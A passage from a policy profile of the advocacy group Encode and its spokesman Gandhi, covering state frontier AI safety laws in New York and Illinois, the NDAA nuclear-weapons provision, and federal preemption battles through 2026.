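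The amended act is mainly a transparency law like California's, requiring developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the plans must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use. The biggest difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours under the act and generally 15 days in California. A strong push to extend the deadline to as many as 15 days failed, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Industry did win softer wording under which only more serious acts count as reportable.

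A short deadline helps most while an incident is still unfolding, though the first report may have to omit facts the company hasn't yet established. The law has critics even in its weakened form. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed it among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

Encode says it "helped pass" the RAISE Act but, unlike with SB 53, doesn't say it was a formal sponsor. Billen was Encode's spokesman when the legislature voted. He told the IAPP that New York was acting before the harm arrived, which lawmakers had failed to do with social media. Gandhi's biography again mentions the act without describing his part.

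### SB 315

Illinois's AI safety law requires independent audits, which California had dropped. Its definitions and thresholds are much the same as those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an outside auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

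The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan but doesn't test the model itself. The audit should catch a company that ignores its published promises, but won't necessarily catch one whose plan is weak. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) reported that a bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further and require independent evaluations of models every four months.

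State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the bill, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July, but local news reports agree on the 6th.

Joseph Dunne, a public policy professor at George Washington University, wrote in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that the three laws looked like an "intentionally coordinated set." Encode's work in all three states is consistent with that, but it can't fully explain why the laws are similar. New York's law came to resemble California's because Hochul cut back a tougher bill after companies lobbied her.

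Revanur argues that each state victory makes the next one easier, and the return of audits is some evidence for this. In September 2026, two months after Pritzker signed SB 315, Newsom signed two bills on independent organisations that verify AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed them. Illinois's example may have helped, but public alarm about AI was also growing, and both governors were possible presidential candidates with reasons to look tough on the industry.

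Encode says on its home page that it helped pass SB 315 and "appeared by Governor Pritzker at the signing ceremony". A photograph in the Springfield Business Journal shows Pritzker signing the bill in Chicago, and the caption describes him as "surrounded by lawmakers and advocates", which is consistent with Encode's account. Neither the caption nor the home page names Encode's representatives at the ceremony, so it is unclear whether Gandhi attended.

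## What has he done on federal AI policy?

Three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Encode helped get a provision on AI and nuclear weapons into federal law, and Gandhi spoke for the group on it. Encode has spent longer fighting over federal preemption, because Congress could use it to override the state laws that Encode was working to pass. Gandhi's biography credits him with a part in both efforts.

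### AI and nuclear weapons

The provision is Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defence policy, and President Biden signed this one on 23 December 2024.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the short section in full. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal, non-binding opinion. Congress thought AI could help protect strategic communications and early warning networks, make military planning more efficient and so reduce the risk of collateral damage, and improve the modelling used to maintain the nuclear stockpile. It added that the country must take "particular care" that AI doesn't make its most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

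In the statement of policy that follows, Congress said that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and named three ways it might. AI could affect how weapons systems work, or the checks that confirm an order came from the command authorities. It could also erode the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", meaning that people must act for a launch to go ahead.

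"Until today, there were zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems," Gandhi said in Encode's press release on Section 1638. Encode also claimed in the release that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making in nuclear command, and that final authority stays "firmly under human control". "Ensures" is too strong, because the section's main verb is "should" and it bans nothing, withholds no money and creates no inspections or penalties. The statement of policy still has some value because it puts the principle into statute, where members of Congress can hold officials to it in hearings, but it gives them little to enforce.

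The third safeguard also covers only the last step, when people carry out a decision the president has already made. An AI system could distort that decision much earlier. For example, FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, wrote in its commentary on the bill that a system might misinterpret a threat meant to deter further attacks as a sign of imminent escalation, or might give the president a ready-made decision and so weaken his sense of responsibility for it. In both cases, people would still have to act to launch the weapons.

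Like Encode, the Center for AI Policy read the section generously. Its *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described the section as a directive that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase that isn't in the section. The phrase fits Section 1627 of the House's earlier defence bill much better. That section would have prohibited federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control. It would have restricted officials, who can't lawfully spend money on something Congress has forbidden them to fund. The compromise bill had the policy statement instead. FCNL had supported the House version but still called the final text a positive step.

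Encode says it helped develop "key aspects" of Section 1638 with the offices of members of the House and Senate armed services committees. It says it led a coalition of former defence officials, AI safety researchers, arms control experts and former National Security Council staff, and it names Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs as its allies in Congress. This is plausible, but it is Encode's own account, and it leaves out what wording Encode contributed and why the spending ban disappeared.

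In 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the *AI Guardrails Act*, which would set binding limits on the Defense Department's use of AI. According to her office's summary, the bill would prohibit the department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement. But in the same document, her office urges the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The bill's nuclear provision would be largely redundant if Section 1638 already ensured human control.

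### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package with a clause that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. States, cities and counties could not have enforced any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The clause would have eliminated almost all such regulation and "replaced it with nothing", as the Institute for Law & AI put it.

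Encode mainly worked with other groups to oppose the clause. It promoted a letter from 260 state lawmakers, who came from every state and were led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. In its statement on the letter, Encode argued that states had protected children, elderly people targeted by scams and hospital patients while Congress failed to act. It also signed a letter on child safety with Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Child safety was a shrewd choice of subject because it appealed to conservatives who had no interest in rules for frontier models.

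The moratorium also had much more powerful opponents. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first supported it and then turned against it. She said it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups, and she wanted federal laws on children's safety and privacy in place before Congress restrained the states. Tennessee had passed the first law to protect musicians from AI voice cloning. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) credits her with leading the effort to kill the proposal.

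A five-year compromise failed to win enough support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. The proposal had been closer to passing than that margin suggests. The House had already approved it, and it had briefly seemed likely to become law. Encode's biography says Gandhi "helped defeat" preemption, which is a reasonable description of his work in such a large coalition. Blackburn's change of mind probably mattered more than anything a single advocacy group did.

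### Fifty sets of rules

The main argument for preemption is that companies can't sensibly follow a different set of AI rules in every state. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association made this case for the moratorium. President Trump later complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that startups would struggle to comply with, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025). He also claimed that US companies would need freedom from cumbersome regulation to beat China. Vice President JD Vance argued that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future.

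The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law.

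How much a patchwork of state laws burdens companies depends on the laws. Colorado's 2024 AI act required risk assessments for AI used in areas such as hiring, health care and housing, so it could affect many ordinary businesses. The frontier AI laws that Encode backed apply mainly to a handful of very large developers. They put little burden on startups, and the large developers can keep track of two deadlines for reporting an accident.

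Supporters of suspending state AI rules for ten years have a better argument about democracy. California's market is so large that companies often follow its rules everywhere, so its legislature can in effect regulate people in other states who never voted for it. That is a good reason for Congress to write national rules, but not to suspend state rules without writing any. Gandhi made the same point to TIME when he said that federal rules must come first.

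### The defence bill and the executive order

The next attempt at preemption came through the NDAA, the annual defense bill that had carried Encode's nuclear provision a year earlier. On 17 November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the bill, and Trump backed the idea online the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Neither chamber had included preemption in its version. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was trying to add it late without a published text, MacKenzie complained in *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the measure.

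The California Attorney General asked congressional leaders to limit the defence bill to defence and said any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". A floor would let states add stronger protections to the federal minimum, which a ceiling would prevent. MacKenzie reports in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that state lawmakers, parents, unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers also objected.

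Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that Scalise gave up in early December, conceding that the NDAA wasn't the "best place" for the measure. Encode also claims some credit for this victory. It may have contributed mostly by coordinating with allies on Billen's monthly calls.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. States that had such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and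 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal law already overrode state laws that require AI models to act deceptively.

An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients to expect states to keep passing and enforcing AI laws, and its *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) predicted that the order's practical effect would be limited for some time. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in June 2026 the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of onerous state laws, which left the Federal Communications Commission waiting, and the FTC still hadn't completed its own task.

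On 1 July the FTC finally asked for comments on a draft statement arguing that federal law overrides a measure like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over it but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but they show that a state can face pressure to weaken a law even when the legal case against it is untested.

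### From a ceiling to a floor

After the Senate vote, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that any new moratorium would have a chance only if it came with substantive federal policy. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that combined the two. The 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use and deploy them.

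Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Encode had worked on all three laws, though Governor Pritzker had not yet signed the Illinois one. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans, including for models used only internally, and could have been liable for up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

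ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but wrote that its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

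Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws protecting minors and rules for businesses that use AI. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targeted, so the narrower bill still covered the three laws Encode cared about most.

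Encode nevertheless welcomed the bill. In *What They're Saying*, from Representative Trahan's office, Calvin called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft and "very much a step in the right direction", though he said important issues remained. The biggest developers would have had to give government-licensed verifiers continuing access to their records and risk assessments, which goes well beyond Illinois's audits. The commerce secretary could have suspended work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which also praised the bill, wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, a sequence Gandhi had also asked for.

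By September, Encode was asking for more. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), Encode and other groups called for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The other signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

On 19 November, Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Two other frontier bills appeared by early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a House draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable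 shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Encode requested in September, because it would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Trahan's bill has no binding federal safety standards. Jacobs, one of Encode's allies on Section 1638, is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

Eighteen months of lobbying against preemption surely contributed to this change, but events did too. In their September letter, the groups cited several whistleblowers' accounts and incidents involving AI agents over the summer. Bullock traced the shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Trump administration officials stopped dismissing the security risks.

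None of these bills has become law. Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's new version, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and any bill would normally need Trump's signature. A federal floor could also lead to disputes over whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which is hard to judge if, for example, the state demands faster reports but weaker audits.

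### Deepfakes and the AI Safety Institute

Encode had a simpler success with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Encode says Gandhi and Billen helped get it signed into law. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the act, also championed the moratorium on state AI laws, which Encode opposed within a few weeks of the signing.

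Encode also campaigned for Congress to authorise and fund the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created inside the Commerce Department to test advanced models. No law established the institute, so a later administration could easily change or close it. Congress didn't pass such a law before Biden left office, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gandhi's current biography doesn't mention the campaign, and his part in it is unclear. The SAFE AI Act would let the renamed centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which is far more power than a testing body usually has.
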